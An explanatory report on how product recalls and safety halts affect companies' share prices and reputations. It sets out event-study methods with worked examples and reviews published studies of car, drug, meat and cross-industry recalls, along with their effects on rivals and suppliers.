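# What product recalls and safety halts cost companies in share price and reputation

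## What counts as a recall or a halt, and how an event study prices it

In a product recall, a company keeps a defective or unlawful product out of use by collecting it, repairing it, refunding buyers or warning them not to use it. Recalls are routine. In the United States, makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment began 997 recalls in 2025, covering 31.3 million items, according to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Companies also halt work for safety reasons on products they have not yet sold, as when a drug maker suspends a trial or an AI developer pauses the training of a model.

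A recall or safety halt has a direct cost in repairs, refunds or idle equipment, and may also cause a reputational loss if customers and lenders trust the company less afterwards. If the company is publicly traded, economists can estimate the two together from how its share price moves around the news, a method called an event study. How to interpret the result depends on which recalls and halts the researcher counted and on what investors already knew.

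### Recalls, withdrawals and halts

The vocabulary differs by product and country. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) draws on some 500 academic and official documents and interviews with 25 practitioners. It defines a recall as an organisation's actions, voluntary or ordered, to prevent the use of consumer goods that have a safety defect or break regulations. Customers need not return the goods, so Tesla carries out a recall when it repairs a safety defect by sending new software to its cars. NHTSA counts such updates as recalls, although Elon Musk has called the term "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The definition excludes airliners because companies, not consumers, buy them. After the 737 Max crashes, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the aviation regulator a "directive", while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for a recall.

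The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes finer distinctions. Under the definitions in eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the federal rules on food and drugs, a firm recalls a product when it removes or corrects something already on the market that the agency considers illegal and would take legal action against. A correction is a repair, relabelling or inspection that leaves the product where it is, so a recall need not involve removing the product. If there is no violation, or only one too minor for legal action, the same removal counts as a market withdrawal. If the product has never left the firm's control, the removal is a stock recovery, which the rules do not count as a recall.

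Stock recovery is the closest equivalent in these rules to a halt before sale, but it covers only goods already made and stored in a warehouse. "Safety halt" is a broader term for any decision to stop developing, releasing or operating a product because of a safety concern, whether or not the firm has sold it.

The FDA also grades recalls by how dangerous the product is. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A Class II product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. A Class III product is unlikely to cause harm.

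These labels affect what investors see. Under the medical device rules in the eCFR, manufacturers need not report market withdrawals, routine servicing or stock recoveries to the agency. Even full recalls mostly go unnoticed. Astvansh and colleagues searched for recall stories in the *Wall Street Journal* and found an average of four a year. A researcher who collects recalls from newspapers therefore gets the large and alarming ones, and a company that quietly stops a product before launch may not appear in any sample.

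### Why "voluntary" often means agreed

Most recalls are legally voluntary, but that doesn't reliably show whether the company wanted them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees some 10,000 types of American household goods, can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court. So the commission negotiates first. The company submits a corrective action plan, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Remedial Actions and Sanctions* the commission may approve the plan or reject it and start formal proceedings. Its staff must count prompt reporting in the company's favour. Tenenbaum, then head of the commission, observed in *Joint Statement of Chairman Tenenbaum* that most firms already treat these voluntary plans as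 binding and bring both in-house and outside lawyers to the negotiation.

The FDA has similar leverage. Astvansh and colleagues point out that it can compel recalls of food and medical devices but not of drugs, and between October 2002 and October 2020 it classed only 0.34% of recalls as mandated or influenced. But under the agency's policy, reproduced in FindLaw's *Recall policy*, a firm that refuses a requested recall may face seizure or other court action. A drug maker's agreement to such a request therefore counts as voluntary, even though refusing could have led to court action.

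NHTSA is unusual in publishing how often it pressed a company to recall. In 2025 it "influenced" 123 of 997 recalls, or 12%, but these covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million items recalled, about half. The average influenced recall covered roughly 128,000 items, against about 18,000 for the others. Researchers who compare proactive with passive recalls have to decide how to classify those made under regulatory pressure, and they do not all draw the line in the same place.

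### The event study, step by step

Later researchers treat MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) as the standard description of the event study method. As MacKinlay summarizes it, the method assumes that in a rational market the effects of an event show up in share prices at once.

The researcher first sets the event date, the day on which investors first learned the news. Ekkayokkaya (2023) stresses in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* that this takes great care, and recalls are hard to date. FDA guidance dates the start of a recall from the firm's first message to its direct customers or to the public, so wholesalers may hear before shareholders do. Astvansh and colleagues trace a 2018 Toyota recall of nearly a million Prius cars. Toyota learned of the wiring defect in February and decided on a recall on 30 August. The business press reported it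 on 4 September, Toyota notified the regulator and issued a press release on the 5th, and the regulator posted the recall in its database on the 7th. A researcher who used the database date and measured returns from one day before to one day after it would miss the days on which the news came out.

Next comes the estimation period, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. In a review of 400 studies that EventStudyTools' *Event Study Application Blueprint* cites, it ran from 30 to 750 days; other work suggests that the exact length matters little above about 100. Researchers prefer daily returns because, as Brooks notes in a textbook chapter on the method, weekly or monthly data need many more firms to detect the same effect. Over this period the researcher fits a line, the market model:

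expected return = a + b × market return

Here *a* is the share's average daily drift when the market stands still, and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. A share with a *b* of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The researcher then turns to the event window, usually a few days around the announcement, and computes for each day:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

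The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. With a sample of N recalls, the researcher averages the N CARs and tests whether the average differs from zero:

t = average CAR ÷ (s ÷ √N)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the CARs across the sample. If recalls had no effect, chance alone would push *t* beyond about 1.96 in either direction only one time in twenty. Researchers call a result past that mark significant at the 5% level.

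### An invented recall in numbers

Suppose a kettle maker has a market value of $5 billion. Over 250 ordinary days its shares had an *a* of 0.02% and a *b* of 1.2. On day 0 it announces that its best-selling kettle can catch fire.

| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.12% | −0.50% |
| 0 | −1.00% | −1.18% | −4.38% | −3.20% |
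| +1 | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.20% | −0.30% |

The expected return on day 0 is 0.02 + 1.2 × (−1.00) = −1.18%. The shares fell 4.38% that day, but 1.18 points of that was expected given the market's 1% fall. Adding up the last column gives a CAR of −4.00%, and 4% of $5 billion is $200 million.

For a single company of this kind, even a 4% drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If the kettle maker's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is 1.5% × √3, or 2.6%. The CAR is only about one and a half times that. A 95% range around the estimated change in value runs from a loss of $455 million to a gain of $55 million.

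Averaging across many recalls makes it possible to detect much smaller effects. If 100 recalls have an average CAR of −1% and a standard deviation of 4%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points and *t* is −2.5. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) therefore regard estimates for single firms as case studies and averages over many firms as far more stable.

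### What the fall measures, and what investors already knew

The kettle maker's $200 million is not a bill but the change in what investors expect the company to earn over the rest of its life, in today's money, since just before the window opened. It includes their guesses about what repairs, lawsuits and lost customers will cost, as well as any good news. Astvansh and colleagues distinguish three effects of a recall announcement: it confirms the defect, reveals the expense of fixing it, and prevents future harm, which is worth something to shareholders.

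The first of those effects can mislead anyone advising a company on whether to recall a product. Managers already know about the defect when they make that decision. If investors would have found out later anyway, part of the $200 million loss comes from having made a dangerous kettle, and the company loses that part with or without a recall. The event study compares the company's value when investors have heard the news with its value when they have not, but the managers are choosing between announcing the defect now and risking that it comes out later.

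Anticipation causes a different error. Suppose newspapers have carried complaints about the kettles for weeks, and investors think a recall 60% likely, at a full cost of $200 million. The share price then already contains 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million of the loss. When the recall comes, only the remaining $80 million goes, and the shares drop about 1.6% instead of 4%. In general:

fall on announcement = (1 − probability investors already assigned) × full cost

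If investors had already put the probability of a recall at 90%, the fall on the announcement is $20 million, or 0.4%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements. If the regulator clears the kettles instead, the company regains the value it lost to the rumour.

In a 2014 study of Toyota's trouble with unintended acceleration, summarised by Astvansh and colleagues, Gokhale, Brooks and Tremblay found no significant share-price reaction to a first, minor recall or to a heavily publicised accident. The shares fell significantly at a later major recall and rose when NHTSA reported that it had found no defect. A researcher who measures only the days around one of these announcements captures a fraction of the total effect, an error that Astvansh and colleagues call partial effect bias. This bias matters when comparing early and late recalls, because investors have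 had longer to price in a recall that follows months of bad publicity, so its announcement can appear to cause only a small loss.

If news of a recall leaks early, the event window can miss part of the loss. If wholesalers talk and half of the kettle maker's $200 million loss reaches the share price a week early, the three-day window records a fall of only about 2%. The researcher can open the window sooner, but each extra day adds noise, and the standard deviation of the CAR grows from 2.6% over three days to 5.0% over eleven. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu make this difficulty explicit as an assumption of limited anticipation, under which the event must not affect returns until a known number of days beforehand, a number the researcher has to supply.

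### Four ways the method misleads

If the kettle maker also reports poor quarterly sales on the morning of the recall, daily returns can't show how much of the 4% is due to each. Researchers drop such cases where they spot them and keep the window short. Turbulent markets are harder to screen out. If the true *b* is 1.5 and the researcher has estimated 1.2, the error is 0.15 points on a day when the market moves by half a percent, but 1.8 points on a day when it falls 6%, which is nearly half of the kettle maker's CAR. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reworked a study of the value of political connections in the 2008 financial crisis, when daily returns exceeded 6% on several event days. The large effect disappeared once they compared the firms with portfolios that had tracked them closely before the event. They still found the ordinary method reliable for short windows and events that arrive at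 random times. Recall studies can use short windows, but it is doubtful that recalls arrive at random times, since companies have some choice about when they announce them.

**The benchmark may contain affected firms.** The market return in the formula is meant to show what would have happened without the recall, but it cannot do so if the index includes firms affected by the same news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, which disclosed a manufacturing delay in July 2020. Shares in its rival AMD rose on the news. AMD's gain would raise an industry index that included it, so the model would predict too high a return for Intel and overstate Intel's loss. When Biogen won approval for an Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Eli Lilly's shares also rose on the news, so using an index that included Lilly would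 understate Biogen's gain.

A recall that moves the industry index can make the measured loss too small or too large. If frightened shoppers avoid all kettles and the index drops 0.5% as a result, a *b* of 1.2 means that 0.6 points of the company's fall are treated as expected. The measured CAR shrinks from −4.0% to −3.4%, which understates the loss by $30 million. If shoppers switch to rival brands instead, the method exaggerates the loss. News about AI is especially likely to distort the estimate because it can move several industries at once. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic introduced a legal plugin in February 2026. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected peers out of the index, using only a broad market index, or looking at price movements within the day.

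The *t*-test above treats every recall as independent evidence, which makes results look too certain when recalls fall on the same dates. If thirty carmakers recall the same faulty airbag in a week when car shares happen to do badly, the researcher has something closer to one observation than thirty, and the standard error comes out too small. It also comes out too small when the test estimates normal volatility from quiet days, because share prices swing more widely on days with big news.

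*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined hacking and other cyber incidents at listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. It found an average three-day return of −0.89%, unadjusted for market movements, which came to $277 billion of lost market value across the sample. A later version, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues), also reports results against a benchmark that accounts for the market and for the returns typical of small companies and of companies with low valuations. Against that benchmark, the average CAR for 126 incidents at 48 firms was −0.84%, with a *t* of −2.58, which would ordinarily count as strong evidence.

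Maréchal and colleagues then corrected the test for correlation between the firms' abnormal returns. The average correlation was just 0.012, but correlation inflates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1) × r), where *n* is the number of firms and *r* the average correlation. For 48 firms, that factor is 1.25. The correction weakened *t* to −2.10. Allowing for the extra volatility of event days as well brought it to −1.23, far short of −1.96, and none of the averages they calculated remained significant after both corrections.

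Cyber incidents may still cost shareholders money. The best estimate is a loss of about 0.8%, but the data would fit, very roughly, anything from a loss of 2.2% to a gain of 0.5%. The $277 billion figure comes from multiplying an uncertain percentage by the market value of some very large companies, so it is just as uncertain. A recall study that reports only the uncorrected test may have the same weakness, especially if its recalls come from one industry and a few bad years.

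A few extreme cases can pull the average loss well above the typical one. If forty-nine recalls each cost the company 0.3% of its value and a fiftieth costs 40%, the average loss is 1.1%, nearly four times the typical loss. In the cyber data, data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant loss, and Maréchal and colleagues put their average cost at $1.9 billion and their median cost at $105 million. Company size probably explains much of the gap, since a 1.3% fall is $13 million for a company worth $1 billion and $13 billion for one worth $1 trillion. A board estimating what its own recall will probably cost needs the median for companies of its size, while an insurer covering hundreds of such companies needs the average, including the outliers.

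## How far share prices fall in large samples of recalls

In most large samples, a company that recalls a product loses between nothing measurable and 2% of its market value around the announcement. Drug recalls have cost several times as much. The results vary partly because losses differ between products and partly because some samples are too small to measure an effect of this size.

### Car recalls

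Research on this question began with *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), which studied large recalls by drug makers and by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. Across 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981, the recalling company's shares lost an average of 2.48% over the eleven trading days centred on the announcement. Stephan (2018) reports this figure, which is significant at the 1% level, in a comparison of car studies in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*.

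Carmakers recall vehicles so often that investors expect recalls, and share prices already reflect part of the cost. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Jarrell and Peltzman corrected for this by comparing periods with a recall to periods without one. A company's market value falls by the unexpected part of the cost if a recall comes and rises by the expected part if it doesn't, so the difference between the two outcomes is the full cost.

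A bigger problem was that the recalls came so close together. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined them in an article of the same title. They reclassified some of the data and kept only recalls whose window didn't overlap with another recall's. According to Stephan, these changes cut the sample from 63 recalls to 29 and the average loss from 2.48% to 0.31%, which was not significant. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect on its own.

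Overlap mattered because when windows coincide, one bad fortnight for car shares counts more than once in the average. The 63 eleven-day windows would have filled about 39% of the trading days in those seven years even if none had overlapped. Car shares were also trailing the market at the time. Jarrell and Peltzman found that between 1975 and 1981 the three companies lost about 0.5% in an average period without a recall.

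In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) counted a recall as major if it covered more than 50,000 cars at General Motors, 20,000 at Ford, 10,000 at Chrysler or 2,000 at American Motors. They found 147 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They then excluded those the *Wall Street Journal* had foreshadowed, since investors might have anticipated them, which left 91. Shares lost an average of 0.64% over the day of the *Journal*'s report and the day before, then gained 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days after the report.

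Jarrell and Peltzman's window ended on the fifth day, so it would have missed a rebound of this kind. Bromiley and Marcus's daily figures add up to a loss of about 1.0% from five days before the report to five days after, but including two more days turns that into a gain of about 0.1%. The rebound may be unrelated to the recalls, though. Bromiley and Marcus compared each share with its own past average rather than with the market, so a general rally a week after some of the recalls would have looked the same.

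The losses were significant only in 1977–78, when they averaged about 1.5% over the two days. Among individual companies, they were significant only at Ford and Chrysler. At the time, the federal regulator was enforcing the law so vigorously that it had more cars recalled than the industry built. Chrysler was at risk of bankruptcy, and Ford was in the news over the safety of its Pinto.

Later studies of cars mostly point to a small effect or none. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) report in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* that Barber and Darrough (1996) did find a significant loss. But an undergraduate thesis by Stephan, with a much larger sample than the studies of the 1980s, found no significant effect in 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average abnormal return over eleven days was a gain of 0.3% (*t*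 = 0.86). That implies a 95% range from a loss of 0.4% to a gain of 1.0%, or somewhat wider if many of the recalls fell close together. A student essay by Guo on 1,165 recalls by ten carmakers over roughly the two decades to 2021 reports a negative but insignificant average abnormal return over seven days.

Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and price them in. This is plausible in a country with almost a thousand vehicle recalls a year, and it would make the average effect of zero weak evidence of what a recall costs. The average also hides some variation. Over five days, 26 of the 201 recalls had a significant effect on their own, when chance would produce about ten.

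### One recall beside ordinary price movements

Even if recalls lower share prices on average, the effect is hard to see in a single case. Bromiley and Marcus's figures imply that a single carmaker's daily return had a standard deviation of about 1.9%, or 2.6% over two days. Their average recall loss was 0.64%, about a quarter of the two-day figure. If a recall lowered the expected return by 0.64 percentage points and changed nothing else, the shares would still rise in about 40% of cases, close to the 39.6% observed in the data.

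Individual recall days look like ordinary trading days. About 5% of Bromiley and Marcus's tests of individual recalls were significant at the 5% level, as chance alone would produce. The *Wall Street Journal* also carried other news about the same company on 64% of the recall days. A manager who had watched only a few recalls could reasonably conclude that investors did not care about them.

The same arithmetic explains much of the disagreement over cars. With a daily standard deviation of 1.9%, a cumulative return over eleven days has a standard deviation of about 6.2%. A researcher would need about 100 independent recalls for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 1.7%, and about 1,200 to detect a loss of 0.5%. Hoffer and colleagues had 29, so on these assumptions their estimate of −0.31% has a 95% range from a loss of 2.6% to a gain of 1.9%. That range just includes the 2.48% loss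 they were disputing. They gave good reasons to distrust the original estimate, but they had too few recalls to show that the true loss was zero.

### Drug recalls

The share-price loss from drug recalls is large enough to detect in a small sample. Jarrell and Peltzman studied 32 recalls from 1974 to 1982, including a few of medical devices. The average loss was 6.13% from four days before the first public news to five days after it, with a *t*-statistic of −6.23. Shares fell in 29 of the 32 cases. The median loss was 5.9%, so a few very large losses do not explain the average.

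The measured loss depends on the window. From two days before the news to three days after it, the average loss was only 2.83%. Shares fell in both the week before and the week after the date Jarrell and Peltzman assigned to each event, which they took as a sign that some news had leaked. Over a window extending fifty days on either side, the loss was 6.74%, so the shares did not recover within that time, although the estimate is very imprecise over so long a period.

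These recalls were unusually serious, since more than half were in the FDA's Class I, the most dangerous category, which made up less than 2% of the agency's recall notices and other citations in the mid-1970s. Losses were larger when the recall was publicized or the company withdrew the product indefinitely. The average loss was 3.76% for the 14 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* did not report and that did not end in withdrawal, 6.36% for 13 that it did report, and 12.18% for five that ended in indefinite withdrawal.

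It makes sense that a drug recall would cost more than a car recall. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Product recalls* that a drug takes ten to fifteen years of research before launch, and the company has to earn back the cost of that research before the patent expires. If the drug proves harmful, the company may have nothing to sell in its place. A dealer can usually replace a faulty car part, and a food company can replace a contaminated batch.

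Drug recalls are also more of a surprise than car recalls because they are rarer. No drug company in Jarrell and Peltzman's sample had more than two separate recalls in about a hundred months, while the carmakers averaged two or three major recalls a year. Carmakers therefore lost more value to recalls each year, even though they lost less per recall. At Jarrell and Peltzman's average loss of about 1.5% per car recall for 1967–81, each carmaker lost roughly 4% of its value a year, compared with about 1% for each drug company in the sample. The doubts about the 1.5% estimate also apply to the 4%.

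### Meat and poultry: hazard, recall size and firm size

Food recalls show most clearly how the loss varies, because the US Department of Agriculture grades each one by hazard and records the weight of product recalled. Pozo and Schroeder (2015), in *Costs of Meat and Poultry Recalls to Food Firms*, studied 163 meat and poultry recalls by 31 listed firms between 1994 and 2013. Across all recalls, share prices did not fall significantly until the fourth day after the announcement. The average loss was 0.63% by the fifth day and 1.05% by the twentieth.

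Almost all of this loss came from recalls of the most dangerous products. In the 115 Class I recalls, mostly of meat that may carry bacteria such as *Listeria* or *Salmonella*, the average loss was 1.15% by day five and 1.64% by day twenty. The five-day loss was about $109 million for the average firm in the sample. Recalls in the two milder classes had no significant effect. Thomsen and McKenzie (2001) found the same pattern in an earlier study of meat and poultry. Bernon and colleagues quote a loss of 0.4% from that study, the smallest in their review.

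The hazard class may matter mainly because dangerous recalls also tend to be large and well publicised. When Pozo and Schroeder held the other characteristics constant, Class I status no longer made a significant difference, but the size of the recall did. A recall 2.7 times the sample average of 42,000 pounds lowered the five-day return by a further 0.27 percentage points, and each additional news article lowered it by 0.10 points.

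Small firms lost a larger percentage of their value. A firm worth $11 billion lost 0.48 percentage points less by day five than one worth $4 billion. If the smaller firm lost 1.15%, or $46 million, the larger one would lose 0.67%, or $74 million, but would be in far less danger. After Hudson Foods, a smaller company, recalled 25 million pounds of ground beef in 1997, it lost Burger King, its largest customer, and ended up as part of Tyson Foods (Pozo and Schroeder, 2013).

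Shares of firms that had already recalled something in the past year did better than those of firms that hadn't, by 1.29 points at day five. Pozo and Schroeder think investors trust a firm that has shown it can manage a recall. But investors could equally have expected another recall from such a firm and already marked down its shares. Announcement-day returns can't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for whether repeated recalls cost a company little.

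More recent data give similar results. Qi and Bovay (2026), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, found an average loss of 1.49% after Class I meat and poultry recalls by listed American firms between 2014 and 2024. The loss was 2.47% by the twentieth day after large recalls and 4.0% by the thirtieth day after recalls for contamination. They found no significant loss after small recalls or recalls for misbranding, which also count as Class I when the hazard is serious enough. They also used two versions of a method that compares recalling firms with firms that had not had a recall by then. The results had the same sign but differed in size, so the exact percentages depend on the method.

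### Samples across industries

Kini and colleagues studied 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods by listed American companies between 2006 and 2010, one of the broadest samples. The average loss over eleven days was 1.72%, or about $286 million. Companies that had invested more in their brands lost less. The sample favours newsworthy recalls because it includes only those with a reliable announcement date in the press. It also covers the financial crisis, when the standard method is least dependable.

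*Product recalls and security prices* (2017) covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. It reports a statistically significant loss on the announcement dates, which varied by industry, and no significant cumulative loss in the period that followed. The shares may not have recovered, because a permanent loss of 1% can be significant over two days but too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements over two months.

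Bernon and colleagues gathered 296 recall announcements from around the world from ten years of the *Wall Street Journal*. They too found a significant loss overall, which differed significantly by industry and level of hazard. Carmakers and drug companies both had significant losses, whereas samples based on the regulator's records showed no significant loss for carmakers. One likely reason is that the *Journal* reports only unusual car recalls.

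The table sets out the studies that give an average. Day 0 is the announcement, or the first news of it.

| Study | Sample | Years | Window (trading days) | Average abnormal return | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 32 drug and device recalls | 1974–82 | −4 to +5 | −6.13% | Yes |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 car recalls | 1975–81 | −5 to +5 | −2.48% | Yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of the same car recalls | 1975–81 | −5 to +5 | −0.31% | No |
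| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 unanticipated car recalls | Eight years within 1967–83 | −1 to 0 | −0.64% | Yes |
| Stephan | 201 large car recalls | 1980–2016 | −5 to +5 | +0.30% | No |
| Pozo and Schroeder | 163 meat and poultry recalls | 1994–2013 | 0 to +5 | −0.63% | At the 10% level |
| Pozo and Schroeder | 115 of these, Class I | 1994–2013 | 0 to +5 | −1.15% | At the 10% level |
| Qi and Bovay | Large Class I meat and poultry recalls | 2014–24 | 0 to +20 | −2.47% | Yes |
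| Kini and colleagues | 816 recalls across industries | 2006–10 | −5 to +5 | −1.72% | Yes |

Published figures extend well beyond this range. *Product Recall*, a 2024 review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, lists losses from 0.24% to 17.36%, along with some insignificant results and one recall after which the shares rose 6.06%. The 17.36% comes from a 2004 paper by Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin that studied only the Firestone tyre recall, so it is weak evidence about recalls in general. Bernon and colleagues take a figure of 10.57% from the same paper.

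Astvansh and colleagues found that nobody had pooled the recall estimates in a meta-analysis, which would test whether journals had favoured the dramatic ones. *Financial Crime and Punishment* is a meta-analysis on a related subject, how share prices react when a listed firm's financial crimes come to light. It combines 480 estimates from 111 studies and concludes that the published losses are exaggerated more than threefold.

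This kind of exaggeration can arise without anyone cheating. If the true loss is 0.5% and a researcher has 100 recalls, the estimate reaches significance only when chance pushes it well above 0.5%, and significant results are easier to publish. Recall studies could have the same problem, and the two largest null results for cars come from student work, which suggests that they might. If the exaggeration were as large as in studies of financial crime, a published average of 1.7% would correspond to a true loss of less than 0.6%. Nobody has tested whether it is that large, so the comparison is only a reason not to assume the table is unbiased.

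### When rivals lose and when they gain

A recall can send customers to rivals or make them doubt the whole category. Jarrell and Peltzman found that rivals' shares fell, although they had thought rivals might gain. In the ten days around a drug recall, a portfolio of about fifty other drug companies lost an average of 1.17%, with a *t* of −3.49. Across 116 car recalls between 1967 and 1981, the other two big carmakers lost 1.01%.

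The car result is doubtful. From 1967 to 1974 rivals gained an insignificant 0.64%, and from 1975 to 1981 they lost 2.40%, almost as much as the recalling company. Over the whole period General Motors lost more during its rivals' recalls (1.59%) than during its own (0.97%), yet its shareholders are unlikely to have cared more about defects in rivals' cars. Recalls were so frequent that the window around a Ford recall would often have included a General Motors recall, or bad news for carmakers in general. Stephan reports that Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on rivals once they had removed the overlaps.

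Jarrell and Peltzman did try to separate the company's own loss from the industry's. They regressed the recalling carmaker's return on the return of its two rivals, which gave on average:

recalling company's return = −1.12% + 0.69 × rivals' return

The recalling company's shares would be expected to fall 1.12% if its rivals' shares did not move, and another 0.69% if its rivals' shares fell 1%. This suggests that a car recall lowered the company's share price beyond any industry-wide fall in the same two weeks, though the estimate relies on the same event windows, which also contain other events.

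The drug figure is harder to dismiss and harder to explain. One company loses 6% while about fifty others lose 1% each, so shareholders of companies that recalled nothing bear most of the loss. Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on the conference paper, put the rivals' combined loss at roughly two to four times the recalling company's. He also calculated that 32 recalls, each taking just over 1% off the industry, would have cost a long-term investor more than 27.5% of the original stake. He found it hard to believe that recalls could reduce demand across the industry so much, and thought it necessary to consider seriously whether the stock market overreacts.

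Another possibility is that investors expect about three such recalls a year. Drug shares should then earn slightly more than normal in the weeks without one, and those gains would offset some of the losses. This would shrink Butters's total even if investors did not overreact, but it would not explain why a rival's recall should matter so much.

Evidence from the broader samples is mixed on whether rivals' share prices also fall. Kini and colleagues found weakly negative returns for rivals, while *Product recalls and security prices* reports that rivals gained in the short term. Astvansh and colleagues consider losses for rivals common enough to list as a possible general rule, but only a meta-analysis could confirm the rule.

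Whether rivals' shares rise or fall probably depends on what the defect reveals about their own products. Kini and colleagues give the examples of lead in toys, sport utility vehicles that roll over, and tampering with capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. In each case buyers had reason to distrust similar products, or regulators had reason to impose new packaging or testing on every company. A fault in one company's assembly line gives them no such reason, and rivals can pick up the lost sales. Jarrell and Peltzman's results for carmakers between 1975 and 1981 loosely fit this pattern. Recalls by Chrysler, the smallest of the three, cost its rivals about half as much as recalls by Ford or General Motors cost theirs, and the loss from Chrysler's recalls was not significant.

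Kini and colleagues also found that rivals lost more when the recalling company lost more, which they interpret as doubt spreading through the industry. They controlled for several firm characteristics, but any news that affected a whole industry during those eleven days would produce the same pattern. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than rivals' average return.

### Suppliers

Suppliers have less to gain from a customer's recall, unless they also sell to the competitors that gain the lost sales. Kini and colleagues found that suppliers that depended on the recalling company for their sales lost an average of 1.23% over eleven days. Those that had invested heavily in equipment or know-how specific to that customer lost more, since they would find it harder to sell to anyone else.

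Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues (2025), in *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain*, studied the car industry, where suppliers make about 70% of a vehicle. They took 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each between 2010 and 2016 and matched the carmakers with listed American suppliers, which gave 896 pairs. Over three days the suppliers' shares lost an average of 0.40%. The smaller loss may reflect the shorter window and a sample that was not limited to suppliers heavily dependent on the recalling company.

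The result is less certain than it would be with 896 independent pairs, because the pairs involve only 46 suppliers and 27 recalls. Each recall contributes about 33 returns from the same industry on the same days, so the effective sample size is much closer to 27 than to 896.

This problem affects comparisons between suppliers less, because a poor week for the industry affects both groups. Suppliers that had voluntarily disclosed information about their customers the year before lost less than those that had not. Pupovac and colleagues argue that investors worry less about one carmaker's trouble when they can see a supplier's other customers. Among suppliers that disclosed how much they sold to the recalling carmaker, those that earned a larger share of their revenue from it lost more.

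The 0.40% figure excludes recalls that the press or the regulator blamed on a supplier's part, such as those for Takata's airbags, so it measures the loss to companies that nobody had accused of causing the defect.

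## Measuring lost reputation through prices, sales and experiments

When a company's shares fall after a recall, investors may expect customers to trust it less, or they may only be accounting for the cost of repairs. Economists subtract the known costs from the fall in market value and treat the remainder as lost reputation. By this method, lost reputation makes up about two-thirds of the damage from accounting fraud and little or none of the damage from pollution. Sales records and experiments can check these estimates because they measure how buyers react rather than how investors expect them to.

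### The residual method

The calculation is simple:

reputational loss = fall in market value − (repairs and refunds + fines + legal settlements)

Suppose the kettle maker that lost $200 million of market value when it announced its recall spends $50 million on refunds, pays $40 million to injured customers and owes a $10 million fine. Its direct costs are $100 million, so the remaining $100 million is the reputational loss.

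For a single company, this estimate is little more than a guess, because it is no more precise than the share-price movement it starts from. Subtracting $100 million of known bills shifts the 95% range for that movement without narrowing it, so the range for the effect on reputation runs from a loss of $355 million to a gain of $155 million.

The remainder can also include costs unrelated to trust. If the company stops making the kettle, it loses the profits the kettle would have earned, even if customers think no less of the company. If those profits were worth $60 million, lost reputation accounts for only $40 million of the fall. The remainder also includes the cost of stricter testing and managers' time.

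Anticipation pushes the estimate the other way. If investors already thought the recall 60% likely, so that the announcement takes only $80 million off the company's value, a researcher who subtracts the full $100 million of bills will conclude that the company's reputation improved by $20 million. If *p* is the probability investors had already assigned to the recall:

measured residual = (1 − p) × reputational loss − p × direct cost

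Researchers estimate lost reputation by subtracting the full direct cost from the fall in share price. If investors had partly expected the news, the fall reflects only part of that cost, and the estimate is too low. A result near zero may therefore mean that customers did not care, or that investors had seen the news coming.

### Recall losses beyond the repair bill

In 1985, Jarrell and Peltzman applied this reasoning to drug and car recalls. They concluded that shareholders in both industries lost considerably more than the recalls cost the companies in repairs and destroyed stock. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman write in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2009) that several later studies of recalls also found an excess loss and attributed it to lost goodwill, an explanation they describe as speculation. Jarrell and Peltzman had listed other possible costs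 of a recall, including lawsuits and changes to how a company works.

Car recalls may not hurt a company's reputation, since the average loss that Hoffer and colleagues found is small and little of it remains after subtracting the cost of repairs.

The drug losses are much larger, and they help test some of the other explanations. In five of the 32 recalls, the company withdrew the product indefinitely, so its shareholders lost the drug's future profits as well as any goodwill. Excluding these five reduces the average loss only from 6.1% to 5.0%. Rivals' shares also fell, although those companies had nothing to repair or refund, so another part of the loss affected the whole industry.

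Lawsuits are harder to rule out, because courts may take years to decide what a company owes people its drug injured. Investors expected these recalls to cost far more than the returned pills, but share prices alone cannot show how much of the difference was expected compensation and how much was lost trust.

### Fraud

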